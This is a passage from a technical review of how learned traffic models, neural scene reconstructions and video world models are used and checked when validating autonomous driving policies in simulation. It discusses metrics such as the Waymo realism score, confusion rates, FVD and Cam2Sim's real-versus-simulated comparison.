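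The score covers ten features. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration and their equivalents for turning), three describe interactions (collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision), and three describe use of the road (leaving it, distance from its edge and running red lights). For each feature, the scoring program sorts the simulated values into bins and finds the share P that landed in the same bin as the recorded value. Ahmadi and colleagues give the formula as

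score = Σ_d w_d × (∏ P_d)^(1/n)

where w_d is the weight of feature d and the product runs over all n combinations of agent and moment. If the shares at three moments are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the feature scores (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3) = 0.43.

Even a perfect simulator would score below 1. Real drivers choose different speeds in the same situation, so a realistic simulator has to spread its predictions over several bins, and only one of them can contain the recorded value. This helps explain why motion scores are so much lower than the others in the results that Pourkeshavarz and colleagues collected:

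| Model | Overall | Motion | Interaction | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 | 0.4931 | 0.8143 | 0.9185 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | 0.4919 | 0.8152 | 0.9176 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 0.4944 | 0.8110 | 0.9201 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 | 0.4927 | 0.8129 | 0.9183 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 | 0.4887 | 0.8116 | 0.9207 |
| CAT-K | 0.7846 | 0.4931 | 0.8106 | 0.9177 |
| SMART | 0.7814 | 0.4854 | 0.8089 | 0.9153 |

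The top four scores differ by 0.0008. Ahmadi and colleagues put the standard error of such a score at about 0.0003, so the order of the four means little. They also suspect that scores have levelled off partly because the metric is inadequate, not because the simulators can't improve further. Waymo held no formal contest in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open, according to its *Challenges* page.

The score is higher when traffic behaves as people usually do, but it can't show whether crashes happen at the right rate. If the recording contains no collision and an agent collides in 2 of the 32 versions, the recorded outcome has a share of 30/32, or 0.94, compared with 1 for an agent that never collides. Kalra and Paddock used a human crash rate of roughly one reported crash per 500,000 miles. At 30 miles per hour, that is one crash in about eight million eight-second clips, so 32 versions of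 a scene can't distinguish a realistic crash rate from zero.

A high realism score doesn't guarantee competent driving either. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared a version of SMART with drivers that had learned mostly by trial and error against copies of themselves. SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755 against 0.725 for the best of the others, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its drives. Ahmadi and colleagues found a similar conflict when they trained SMART further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives numerical rewards. Rewarding it for avoiding collisions and staying on the road lowered the realism score from 0.7804 to 0.7786. Rewarding each rollout according to how much the score would fall without it raised the score to 0.7830.

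*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* also points out that the challenge scores only selected agents in each scene, so it separately checks all moving agents for collisions, road departures and traffic violations.

### When something else drives the ego vehicle

For validation, the biggest gap in the challenge is that entrants also simulate the ego vehicle. Waymo requires them to keep the ego vehicle's model separate from the rest of the traffic, so that new driving software could in principle replace it. The score does not measure what happens after that replacement.

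Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Beyond Simulation* on 4,393 scenes, or 10% of the evaluation set. They simulated each scene twice, first with the traffic model controlling every road user, including the ego vehicle, and then with the ego vehicle repeating its recorded movements while the model controlled the others. Repeating the ego vehicle's real drive is a sensible test because the recording shows how the surrounding drivers responded to it.

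In one scene, the model TrafficBots V1.5 predicted that the ego vehicle would continue through a junction, followed by another car. In the recording, the ego vehicle had stopped when the light turned yellow. When the researchers replayed that stop, the simulated car behind did not react and hit the ego vehicle. A developer testing a policy in this simulator would see a crash even though the policy had driven well, and a policy trained in it could learn not to stop at yellow lights.

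The realism score hardly changed in most scenes, but it changed a great deal in a minority. The researchers left the ego vehicle out of the score because its replayed movements match the recording by definition. TrafficBots' score changed by 0.025 on average for the agents that the challenge normally scores, and by 0.042, or 68% more, for agents whose presence had influenced the ego vehicle's driving. These agents matter most in a safety test, but the challenge does not always score them.

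Schofield and colleagues also counted the scenes with large changes in score. Their simulation confusion rate is the share of scenes in which replaying the ego vehicle lowers the score by more than 0.05, whether or not the score includes the ego vehicle. Their policy confusion rate is the share in which the score of the other agents rises by more than 0.05. A rise suggests that the model's version of the ego vehicle had been disrupting the traffic.

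| Model | Realism score | Simulation confusion | Policy confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% | 6.4% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% | 6.3% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2% | 0.3% |

These rates cover only the agents in the standard challenge. Adding the agents that had influenced the ego vehicle raised the rates for TrafficBots to 24.8% and 10.9%.

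GUMP had a better realism score than TrafficBots but was confused about twice as often, while SMART had the best score and was almost unaffected. A developer therefore can't rely on the score to choose a traffic model for testing. Schofield and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models were trained. TrafficBots and GUMP were trained in rollouts where they controlled every agent, so they could come to rely on other cars behaving as predicted. SMART was trained on recorded histories, in which it controlled no agents.

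This seems to complicate the remedy for accumulating errors, which is to train models on their own rollouts. Such training improves the models, but it may also make them depend on controlling every road user. Several models near the top of the leaderboard are versions of SMART with this extra training. They may have lost some of SMART's robustness, but Schofield and colleagues did not test them.

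Schofield and colleagues propose control dropout as a remedy. During training, each agent has a 10% chance of following its recorded path instead of the model's prediction, so the model has to handle road users it doesn't control. This cut the simulation confusion rate of TrafficBots by more than half and almost eliminated policy confusion, with only a small loss of realism. However, in both training and testing, the uncontrolled agents followed paths that human drivers had taken. An ADS may brake earlier or wait longer than any of those drivers.

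Pourkeshavarz and colleagues came closer to that situation by letting separate planning programs drive the ego vehicle through AutoWorld's traffic. With a rule-based planner, the ego vehicle's collision rate with other agents was 10.48%, compared with 34.51% in traffic from Nexus, an earlier diffusion model. With a learned planner, the rates were 13.05% and 38.29%. AutoWorld's traffic got worse when AutoWorld no longer controlled the ego vehicle, with time spent off the road rising from 5.93% to about 13%. The test also can't show how many of the collisions were the planner's fault.

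### Judging reactions that nobody recorded

Once the ego vehicle does something new, no recording shows how the other drivers would have responded. Generative world models are neural networks that produce future camera images from past ones and the ego vehicle's actions. Researchers who build them have started asking people to judge the simulated drivers' responses instead. This check is needed because in many of these models, as in log replay, the other vehicles don't react to the ego vehicle. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) describes a class of world models in which the ego vehicle moves freely while the vehicles around it follow prescribed paths.

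*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo et al., 2026), from Nvidia and the South Korean university KAIST, predicts the other vehicles' movements itself. It was trained to generate a simple overhead view of the road together with the camera video. The overhead view shows where each vehicle is, even when another vehicle hides it from the camera. In one example, a following car slows down after the ego vehicle cuts into its lane.

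To measure how surrounding vehicles react, the researchers gave the ego vehicle manoeuvres that differed from the recording. They then showed 25 people 15 pairs of videos each and asked in which video the surrounding vehicles moved and behaved more realistically. One video in each pair came from BirdDreams and the other from a version of an earlier model, OmniDreams, that also had to predict the traffic by itself. The instructions explained that a crash is realistic if the ego vehicle leaves no time to avoid it. Of the 375 judgments, 57% favoured BirdDreams, 24% favoured OmniDreams and 19% were ties.

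Participants could also list what was wrong with the video they had rejected:

| Fault in the rejected video | OmniDreams | BirdDreams |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion, such as sliding or vanishing | 27% | 9% |
| Unnatural driving | 24% | 6% |
| No appropriate reaction | 19% | 11% |

The percentages are shares of all 375 comparisons. BirdDreams lost 24% of them, so participants complained about a missing reaction in nearly half of its losses, compared with a third of OmniDreams's. BirdDreams has therefore improved more on motion than on reactions, and missing reactions are now the most common complaint about it. The study's automatic measurements cover image quality and how closely the ego vehicle follows its commanded path, so the human judgments are its only measure of how the traffic reacts.

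*ReactDrive*, another model from the same month, did even better with human judges. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that people preferred its traffic reactions in 96.0% of 623 comparisons with five other models. ReactDrive first predicts the positions and speeds of the other agents and then generates video to match. But it makes only one such prediction for a given history and ego manoeuvre, so the van driver's predicted response stays the same between runs even when the video varies. One response may be enough to find some failures, but estimating a crash rate requires the full range of responses and how often each occurs. Human judges can't supply those frequencies, because they can tell whether a reaction looks plausible but not whether it happens in 5% of cases or 0.5%.

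### Learned traffic compared with rule-based drivers

Learned traffic is more varied than rule-based traffic. Rahmani and colleagues note that rules such as the Intelligent Driver Model capture overall traffic patterns but do not easily reproduce the differences between individual drivers. A learned model can produce several responses to the same situation. In one BirdDreams scene, the same starting image and ego manoeuvre led to a collision in one run and none in another. Learned models also handle turning, giving way, cycling and walking with the same method, whereas the Intelligent Driver Model covers only how a car follows the one ahead. Learned models are therefore more useful for testing at busy junctions, where the outcome depends largely on who hesitates and who goes first.

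Learned traffic models are worse at basic driving than rule-based ones. In ordinary nuPlan scenes, AutoWorld had a collision rate of 8.14%, the lowest of seven learned models, and the other six ranged from 23.81% to 36.93%. Cars that follow the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model don't run into the car ahead as long as they can brake hard enough. An engineer who finds a crash in learned traffic has to work out whether the policy under test or a simulated driver caused it.

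Rule-based drivers are also easier to direct. If a test needs a car to cut in 5 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, an engineer can script it. Ahmadi and colleagues had to train their model further before they could send agents to chosen destinations. Even then, agents failed to pass within 2 metres of their goal in 9.2% of cases, compared with 16.6% without the extra training. The 16.6% is fairly low because the goals were where the real road users had ended up, and more unusual destinations would be harder to reach.

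Faults are also harder to correct in a learned model. If its cars follow too closely, there is usually no headway setting to adjust, so the developers have to retrain the model. Retraining can change how it behaves in other situations, so they must also repeat the tests it had already passed.

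## Rebuilding recorded drives as camera and lidar data

A learned traffic model outputs positions and speeds, but an end-to-end policy also needs camera images. These must closely match what real cameras would record, because nobody chooses which features a neural network relies on. A network trained on real streets may find the edge of the road by the texture of the kerb or the shadows under parked cars. If the simulator draws the kerb in the right place but with the wrong texture, the network may steer differently than it would on the real street.

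A reconstruction-based simulator renders new images from a 3D copy of a street, which developers fit to a recording of a real drive instead of drawing by hand.

### From a recording to a new image

The process starts with a drive recorded by the vehicle's sensors. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto uses images from seven cameras, lidar points and odometry, a running estimate of the vehicle's own movement. The software needs each camera's position at every moment.

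Developers next separate moving objects from the background, because no single fixed shape can match all the images of a scene that a van drives through. They put a 3D box around the van in each frame and model the van in coordinates that move with the box. The road and buildings stay in fixed coordinates. An engineer can later send the van along a different path by moving its box.

Developers then fit the 3D model, usually using either a neural radiance field (NeRF) or 3D Gaussian splatting. A NeRF is a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a colour and a density. To render a pixel, the program follows a line from the camera into the scene and queries the network at many points along it. 3D Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a large collection of soft-edged ellipsoids called Gaussians, each with a position, size, rotation, opacity and colour.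 *Instant NuRec* (2026), from NVIDIA, uses about 6.3 million Gaussians for a scene built from 18 frames.

Both methods calculate the colour C of a pixel by combining everything along the line of sight, numbered from nearest to farthest:

C = Σᵢ cᵢ · αᵢ · ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the colour of item i, and αᵢ is the share of light from behind the item that it blocks at this pixel. The product is the share of item i's light that gets past everything in front of it. For a Gaussian, α is its opacity multiplied by e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance in the image between the pixel and the Gaussian's centre, measured in standard deviations. The Gaussian therefore fades towards its edge.

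Suppose two Gaussians lie in front of a sky with a brightness of 250, on a scale from 0 to 255. The nearer one has an opacity of 0.99 and a brightness of 200, and its centre is one standard deviation from the pixel, so its α is 0.99 × 0.61 ≈ 0.6. The farther one has an α of 0.5 and a brightness of 100.

C = 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 250 = 120 + 20 + 50 = 190

To fit the scene, the program renders it from a recorded camera position, compares the result with the recorded image and adjusts the Gaussians to reduce the difference. In *RECAST*, it repeats this 30,000 times for each scene. If the recorded pixel in the example were darker than 190, the program could darken either Gaussian or make the farther one more opaque. It needs images of the same spot from other angles to determine which change is right, so the fit is most reliable where many cameras recorded the same surface.

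During a test, the program uses the same formula to compute the view from the ego vehicle's current position. If the car brakes early and stops 30 metres short of its recorded stopping point, it is still on the recorded path, so the cameras have already recorded the buildings from that spot. But no camera recorded the street from where the car would be if it moved 3 metres into the next lane.

### Adding lidar

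*UniSim* (2023), an early closed-loop sensor simulator of this kind, used neural radiance fields. In *Neural Rendering for Autonomous Driving*, Lindström (2026) describes two later methods he contributed to. NeuRAD (2024) modelled the flaws of real sensors more closely, and SplatAD (2025) used Gaussians instead of radiance fields. SplatAD renders camera and lidar data in real time and cut training and rendering times by about a factor of ten.

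NeuRAD models rolling shutter, which occurs because many sensors do not capture the whole scene at once. A lidar that rotates ten times a second needs 0.1 seconds for a full scan, and a car at 20 m/s moves 2 metres in that time, so a simulator that treated the scan as instantaneous could misplace points by up to 2 metres. NeuRAD also models how a laser beam widens with distance and how some pulses never return, for example because they hit glass or dark paint. A model fitted to a recording can learn where the real sensor had gaps, whereas CARLA drops points at random.

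Blending also causes more trouble for lidar than for cameras. If the two Gaussians in the example were 10 and 30 metres away, their weights of 0.6 and 0.2 would give an average distance of 15 metres. At the edge of a van, a blended distance like this puts a lidar point in empty air, whereas a blended colour looks natural. A model can also render good images from inaccurate geometry. Removing the penalty for wrong distances from *Instant NuRec*'s training reduced image quality only slightly, but raised the average distance error from 6.9% to 10.3%. *Instant NuRec* produces only camera images, and a companion project handles lidar.

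### AlpaSim combines learned images with explicit geometry

NVIDIA released AlpaSim, an open-source simulator, in October 2025. By default, its images come from NuRec, NVIDIA's Gaussian reconstruction system. According to NVIDIA, a central program passes data between separate programs for the driving policy, the images, the other road users, and the ego vehicle's control and physics. A developer can replace any of these without rewriting the rest. One release contains 913 scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five hours of driving.

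*Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) lists AlpaSim's default rules for deciding whether a run failed, which use vehicle outlines and a map rather than the images. The ego vehicle is at fault in a collision that involves its front or side. It is off the road if its outline touches a road edge and is not fully inside the lane area. It is in the wrong lane if its heading differs from the lane's direction by more than 120 degrees. A blurred van therefore can't register as a crash by itself, but a reviewer can dispute the 120-degree threshold as easily as a number in a hand-built simulator.

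The images can still cause a crash by misleading the policy, as in the *RECAST* tests, which also used boxes to detect collisions. The planner avoided a collision in 12 of 54 runs (22.2%) when the other car was reconstructed from the recording alone, and in 34 of 54 (63.0%) when a more complete version of the same car was used. The runs covered only nine scenes, but the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 26 percentage points. Nobody drove these situations on a real road, so the rate at which the planner would avoid collisions there is unknown.

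By default, the other road users in AlpaSim repeat their recorded movements, so it has the problems of log replay despite its realistic images. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim driving challenge, an ego vehicle that stops at the right time but sets off later than the human driver did is hit by the car behind. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) notes that AlpaSim leaves rear collisions out of its at-fault count. These can be most of the total. In a test reported in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), NVIDIA's policy Alpamayo 1.5 had a collision rate of 6.9% over 574 scenes and a rear-collision rate of 5.3%. The paper does not say how many of the rear collisions a real driver in the car behind would have avoided. Leaving them out removes many spurious failures, but it also misses collisions caused by a policy that brakes sharply for no reason in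 fast traffic.

Some front collisions may be spurious too. Gao and colleagues trained three versions of their own policy, which together had 44 at-fault front collisions. They knew the human driver's timing in 35 of them, and in 31 of those the policy was ahead of the human, typically by 2 seconds. In some of these cases, a real driver crossing the junction might have slowed down. The challenge's scoring also ignores traffic lights, so a policy can run a red light without losing points.

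Developers can reduce these problems by installing a reactive traffic model. NVIDIA has said it will add some, including CAT-K. Developers would then have to justify two learned models, one for the images and one for the traffic.

### One street in reality and in two simulations

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) compared reconstructed images with hand-built ones by driving the same street in reality and in simulation. The street was a 450-metre residential road in Munich with three bends and parked cars. The system tested was DAVE-2, a neural network that turns images from one front camera into steering commands. A separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h.

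Cam2Sim builds a CARLA scene from the recording, with the road layout taken from OpenStreetMap and the parked cars placed where they were detected. The team ran the network three times with CARLA's ordinary images and three times with images from a Gaussian reconstruction, while CARLA simulated everything else.

| Measure | Real street | Reconstructed images | Plain CARLA images |
|---|---|---|---|
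| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of route completed | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 21%, 23%, 20% |
| Type of failure | None | None | Left the road twice, hit a car once |
| Fréchet distance from the real path | 0 m | 2.22 m | Not reported |
| Share of path points outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | Not reported |
| Average distance outside the corridor | 0 m | 0.33 m | Not reported |
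| Average steering jitter | 1.167 rad/s | 0.867 rad/s | Not reported |
| Maximum steering jitter | 6.452 rad/s | 4.983 rad/s | Not reported |

With plain CARLA images, a developer would have seen three spurious failures. The reconstruction removed them, but the car did not drive exactly as it had on the real street. The Fréchet distance between the simulated and real paths, which is roughly the largest gap when they are matched point by point in order, was 2.22 metres, more than the width of a car. The car was outside the corridor for two-thirds of its path, by about half a metre on average at those points. Its steering was about 26% smoother than in reality. A simulator that makes steering look smoother than it is could hide a real problem on a narrower street.

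The study is small, and by the same calculation as for death-free miles, three successful runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%. The team tested one network on one street at low speed, with no moving traffic. The CARLA scene also lacked roadside elements, which the team plans to add, so a carefully built copy of the street might have done better. Still, the results show that changing only the images can reverse a test's verdict, since the two simulations were otherwise identical.

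### Checking a scene against its own recording

Unlike learned traffic, a reconstruction has a correct value for every pixel, because it copies one place at one time. Developers can leave some recorded frames out of the fit, render the scene from those camera positions and compare the results with the real images. They can discard a scene that fails this check before any policy drives in it.

*Instant NuRec* reconstructs two-second clips from Waymo's public recordings. Its model received four frames from each clip and was scored on frames it had not received. The typical error was equivalent to about 10 brightness levels out of 255 over the whole image, and about 14 on vehicles and other movable objects. After a correction for overall scale, the model's distances differed from real lidar measurements by 7.6% on average.

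Jannussi and colleagues compared 3,144 images with the original recording. The typical error was about 37 brightness levels for the reconstruction and 70 for plain CARLA. The reconstruction's error is much larger than *Instant NuRec*'s, but the two are not directly comparable because *Instant NuRec* was tested on very small images, which hide fine errors.

Pixel errors also do not show whether a driving system would respond differently to real and rendered images. Lindström calls the difference in how a system perceives real and rendered data the real-to-sim gap. Developers can measure it by running the same object detector on both sets of images and comparing the results. He reports that better rendering correlates with better detection, and that further training can make a detector less sensitive to rendering faults without making it worse on real images. A developer who retrains the policy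 in this way for testing also has to deploy the retrained version, because otherwise the system tested is not the one on the road.

The gap can be large for policies that never trained in the simulator. Gao and colleagues ran four such published planners in AlpaSim, and each scored zero in at least half of 433 scenes. They conclude that these scores reflect the unfamiliar simulator as much as the planners' driving ability.

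### Views and conditions missing from the recording

Frames left out of the fit still come from the recorded path, so they can't show how good the images are 3 metres to the side. To measure this, *OmniDreams* grouped simulated drives by their average distance from the recorded path and compared the videos with real ones. NuRec's images were close to real near the path but became much less realistic farther away, and they degraded more than those of OmniDreams, a generative world model. Typical faults include blur, double outlines and floating fragments.

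NVIDIA's test protocol for Alpamayo counts a collision or road departure only if the ego vehicle is within 4 metres of its recorded path. This excludes failures that bad images might have caused, but it also excludes a collision that happens after the policy swerves 5 metres off that path. The AlpaSim challenge instead gives zero to any run that strays 4 metres or more from the route corridor, which can penalise a harmless detour.

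Some surfaces are missing even close to the path. If the recording vehicle followed a car throughout the clip, its cameras never recorded the front of that car, so the reconstructed front may be distorted or absent when the ego vehicle overtakes. *RECAST* fills in the missing sides with a model trained on images of about 12,000 real vehicles. The result is plausible, but the added sides are guesses that nobody can check against the recording. *RECAST* does not yet cover pedestrians, who are also difficult because their arms and legs swing as they walk. *Instant NuRec* moves each part of a moving object in straight lines between three positions, which is too coarse to reproduce that swing.

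The lighting is also fixed, because the fitted colours include the sunlight and shadows of the original drive. If an engineer moves a car from the sun into the shade, it stays bright. *RECAST* places a flat black Gaussian under each inserted car to imitate its shadow. To test the same junction at night or in heavy rain, a developer normally needs another recording or a model that can generate the change.

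The computing time needed to rebuild drives has fallen sharply. NuRec needs about 75 minutes to fit one scene, or roughly 1,140 hours for 913 scenes. *Instant NuRec* uses a network trained on about 40,000 clips to predict the Gaussians directly, which takes 1.5 seconds per scene, or 23 minutes for all 913. The images are slightly worse, but five policy configurations tested in 140 scenes ranked in the same order with both methods. A developer can therefore use the fast version to compare policies where the slow one would have been good enough, but the test did not include real driving.

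Recording the scenes is harder to speed up. A rare event has to happen in front of a vehicle with suitable cameras, and each recording covers one street in one set of conditions. Ordinary dashcams capture many more such events. *Dash2Sim* (2026) recovered vehicle paths, distances and object tracks for 4,244 scenes from 4,375 dashcam videos. These are enough to recreate the traffic, but rendering realistic images from new viewpoints is more difficult. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that Gaussian splatting needs overlapping views and accurate camera positions, and a single dashcam often provides neither.

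## Generating driving scenes with video world models

Unlike a reconstruction, a generative world model can simulate an event without a recording of it. For example, it can generate video of a snowstorm or a wrong-way driver on a street where no test vehicle ever encountered one. But much of what the video shows never existed, so there is often nothing to compare it with.

### One pass through the loop

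OmniDreams, a world model that NVIDIA released in June 2026, can replace the NuRec reconstructions as the image source in AlpaSim. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, it has four inputs:

| Input | What it controls |
|---|---|
| First image from each camera | How the street looks at the start |
| Text prompt | Weather, light and time of day |
| Layout drawing | Lanes, signs, boxes for other road users, and where the cameras are |
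| Recently generated frames | Continuity from one moment to the next |

Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car and the policy brakes. AlpaSim computes where the ego vehicle will be over the next half second and draws the lanes and boxes as its cameras would show them from those positions. The box around the car ahead shrinks because the gap is growing. OmniDreams fills that box with a car that looks like the one in the previous frames and generates the road, buildings and sky around it. The policy plans again from the new images, and the loop repeats.

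Other road users' paths usually come from a recording or a separate traffic model. When OmniDreams uses recorded traffic that cannot react, it has the same problems as log replay. BirdDreams and ReactDrive avoid this by predicting the other vehicles' movements themselves.

OmniDreams generates frames in chunks. With four cameras, a chunk has 16 frames and covers 0.53 seconds. AlpaSim has to set every road user's path for the whole chunk before OmniDreams can generate it. If a pedestrian steps into the road just after a chunk begins, the policy can't change course until the next one. At 15 m/s, the car travels 8 metres in that time. NVIDIA's usual test protocol lets the policy replan ten times a second, or every 1.5 metres at that speed. The longer delay could cause a collision that the same policy would avoid on the road.

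Generated weather also changes only the image, because the text prompt goes to the video model while a separate program computes the ego vehicle's motion. If an engineer asks for snow, the road turns white but keeps the grip of a dry road unless the engineer also lowers the friction in the motion program. Without that change, the test can show whether the policy recognises the lane in snow, but not whether the car would stop in time.

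Unusual objects cause a similar mismatch. NVIDIA found that adding an animal to the first image often produced visual faults, because the layout had no box for it. NVIDIA therefore trained a variant without some of the boxes for moving objects, so that the model learned to continue an object's movement from the images alone. But AlpaSim detects collisions from boxes, so it will not register a crash if the policy drives into an animal that has none.

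### From general video to driving

OmniDreams is a diffusion model, like AutoWorld, but it generates video instead of movements. During training, the program takes a real video x in compressed form and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the real video, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network u receives the mixture, the value of t and the conditions c, such as the prompt and the layout. It learns to estimate the difference between the noise and the video, v = ε − x, by reducing the average loss

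L = ‖u(x_t, t, c) − v‖²

For example, if one number in the compressed video is x = 0.8, with ε = −0.4 and t = 0.5, then the mixture x_t is 0.2 and the correct v is −1.2. If the network estimates v correctly, the program can recover the original number by computing x_t − t · v = 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

To generate a new video, the program starts from pure noise. Many videos would fit the conditions at that point, so the network's first estimate is close to a blurred average of them. The program moves a small step from the noise toward this estimate and runs the network again, often repeating this dozens of times. Different starting noise leads to a different video.

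OmniDreams starts from Cosmos-Predict 2.5, NVIDIA's general-purpose video model, which learned from general video with a far greater variety of storms, animals and people than a fleet's recordings contain. NVIDIA then trained it on 16,600 hours of driving video, followed by another 4,944 hours in which every clip came with a layout drawing. This last stage teaches the model to place a car where the layout has a box. The clips came from 15 countries and were recorded with test drivers at the wheel.

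Developers change the mix of driving situations in the training data. NVIDIA removed repetitive clips, such as straight motorway driving, and gave more weight to construction zones and rare weather. The ZYT AI Team's *ZYT-World* (2026) describes a model for a production car's seven cameras, trained on millions of clips after similar rebalancing. Rain, fog and snow still made up only about 6.3% of the data, and speeds above 86 km/h less than 1%. These shares show where the model had few examples to learn from, but the ZYT team notes that they do not measure how well it generates each rare condition. Because of the rebalancing and the scarcity of recorded crashes, the frequency of an event in generated video cannot be used to estimate its frequency on the road.

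### Drift in long rollouts

In the notation used earlier, an ordinary sensor model produces an image o from the current state s alone. A world model also uses its own earlier images:

p(next chunk | previous images, layout, prompt)

Errors build up as they do in learned traffic models. If the model generates a slightly blurred kerb, it continues the video from that blurred kerb.

OmniDreams reduces the drift by training on its own output. It generates a clip from its own earlier frames, and training adjusts the model so that complete clips look more like real ones. Comparing individual frames would not work because the generated drive no longer matches any recording. NVIDIA continued this training using a second "teacher" model trained on longer clips.

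To measure the remaining drift, NVIDIA split 20-second rollouts into four parts and compared each part with real driving videos using Fréchet video distance (FVD). FVD uses a neural network to summarise each video as a list of numbers, then compares the average and spread of these numbers between the generated and real videos. Lower values are better, but the scale has no natural unit, so only values from the same test are comparable.

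| Part of the rollout | Teacher trained on short clips | Teacher trained on longer clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 seconds | 109.3 | 95.5 |
| 5–10 seconds | 183.0 | 151.0 |
| 10–15 seconds | 258.3 | 202.5 |
| 15–20 seconds | 409.2 | 268.4 |

Even with the better teacher, the distance nearly triples within 20 seconds. NVIDIA says quality stays decent after minutes, which may be true for a human viewer, but a driving policy can respond to faults that people overlook. A crash 18 seconds into a rollout therefore needs more checking than one after 3 seconds. Developers should set a maximum rollout length as part of the validity envelope, the declared conditions within which the simulator's results have been checked.

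Limited memory causes another kind of inconsistency. To save computing time, the four-camera version of OmniDreams keeps only the last 32 frames, or about one second, plus information from the first image. The layout preserves the position of every box, but a shop front that has been out of view for longer than that may look different when it reappears. ZYT-World has the same problem when a car comes back to a place by another route, so its developers added a memory that supplies earlier views of the place. To train it, they used Gaussian splatting to render nearly a million clips of recorded streets from other paths, and paired each clip with the original recording.

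### The Waymo World Model

Waymo announced its own world model in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo aimed to simulate situations that its fleet had never recorded. Its examples include a tornado, an elephant, a driver going the wrong way, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

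Waymo trained Genie further so that it produces the lidar returns of Waymo's own sensors as well as camera images. Waymo's cars use both, so a test with camera images alone would leave out part of the system. The accuracy of the generated lidar data is difficult to check for rare scenes. A model can learn what a flood looks like from ordinary video, but the video contains no lidar measurements. Still water can reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor, so a real scan of a flooded road may have gaps where a dry road would return points. If the fleet has recorded few floods, the model has to infer this pattern from other scenes.

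Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can change the ego vehicle's driving, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. They can change the layout, including the roads, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users. They can also describe the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words. In addition, the model can convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded. Waymo considers this the most realistic option because the scene comes from actual footage. This conversion avoids some of the difficulties of reconstructing a scene from a single dashcam, but the model must generate whatever the dashcam did not record.

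The announcement contains no accuracy figures. Waymo does not report how closely the generated lidar matches real scans, how often a generated car appears in the wrong place, or whether its driving software behaves the same way in a real drive and a generated version of it. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, Waymo cites internal benchmarks as evidence that the model has "the highest level of realism to date", but the article gives no numbers from them.

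In the same article, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, objected to using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, asked where the ground truth is when one AI system tests another. Their concern is most serious when the simulator and the policy share the same gaps. If neither has learned what a particular closure sign means, the simulator may generate traffic that ignores the sign, and the policy will pass the test by ignoring it too. Developers can reduce this risk by comparing the simulator with recordings that neither system trained on. Waymo responded by citing its safety record on the road, which is good evidence about its cars but supports the simulator only indirectly.

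### Replacing NuRec with OmniDreams

As further evidence for OmniDreams, NVIDIA tested four driving policies in 20-second rollouts of 501 recorded scenes, once with images from NuRec and once with images from OmniDreams. The starting positions, traffic and physics programs were the same, so differences between the results came from the images. NVIDIA also made the policies replan every 0.53 seconds in both simulators, to match the length of OmniDreams's video chunks.

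Three of the policies were versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 that received images from four cameras, two cameras or one. NVIDIA built the fourth by training OmniDreams itself to output a driving path. The policies ranked in the same order in both simulators by total collisions and road departures. The policy built from OmniDreams had the fewest, followed by Alpamayo with four cameras, two cameras and one.

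NVIDIA concludes that OmniDreams is "a faithful proxy of the real world" for testing policies in closed loop, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Removing cameras from a policy was likely to make it worse in any reasonable simulator, so the order of the three Alpamayo versions may have been predictable. If it was, only the fourth policy's rank was uncertain, and an unrelated test would have had a 25% chance of producing the same overall ranking. If all 24 possible rankings of the four policies had been equally likely, that chance would have been about 4%.

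The fourth policy might also have had an advantage in OmniDreams because it was developed from the same network that generated the images. This advantage can't fully explain its rank, since the policy also came first in NuRec, but it could have inflated the policy's lead in OmniDreams.

The reference in this comparison was another simulator, NuRec. NVIDIA argues that NuRec is a good substitute for reality because the comparison counted incidents only when the ego vehicle was within 4 metres of its recorded path, where a reconstruction is most accurate. Even close to the recorded path, the steering network in Munich drove differently with reconstructed images than on the real street. Both sets of runs also used the same traffic, so a van that failed to brake would cause the same spurious collision in both, and the results would still agree.

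The 4-metre limit also restricts the comparison to small deviations, where a developer least needs a generative model. For larger deviations, NVIDIA compared only video realism, using FVD, and NuRec's images degraded more than those from OmniDreams. Both systems rendered the same saved closed-loop paths, so neither had an easier route.

FVD measures how closely a set of generated videos resembles real driving videos overall. It can't show whether a generated view of a particular street from 5 metres to the left is correct. Suppose a parked lorry hid a side street from the recording vehicle, and the policy takes a path from which the side street would be visible. NuRec may show a blur or a hole there, so an engineer can see that the run is unreliable. OmniDreams will show a convincing side street, and nothing in the image indicates that it is made up.

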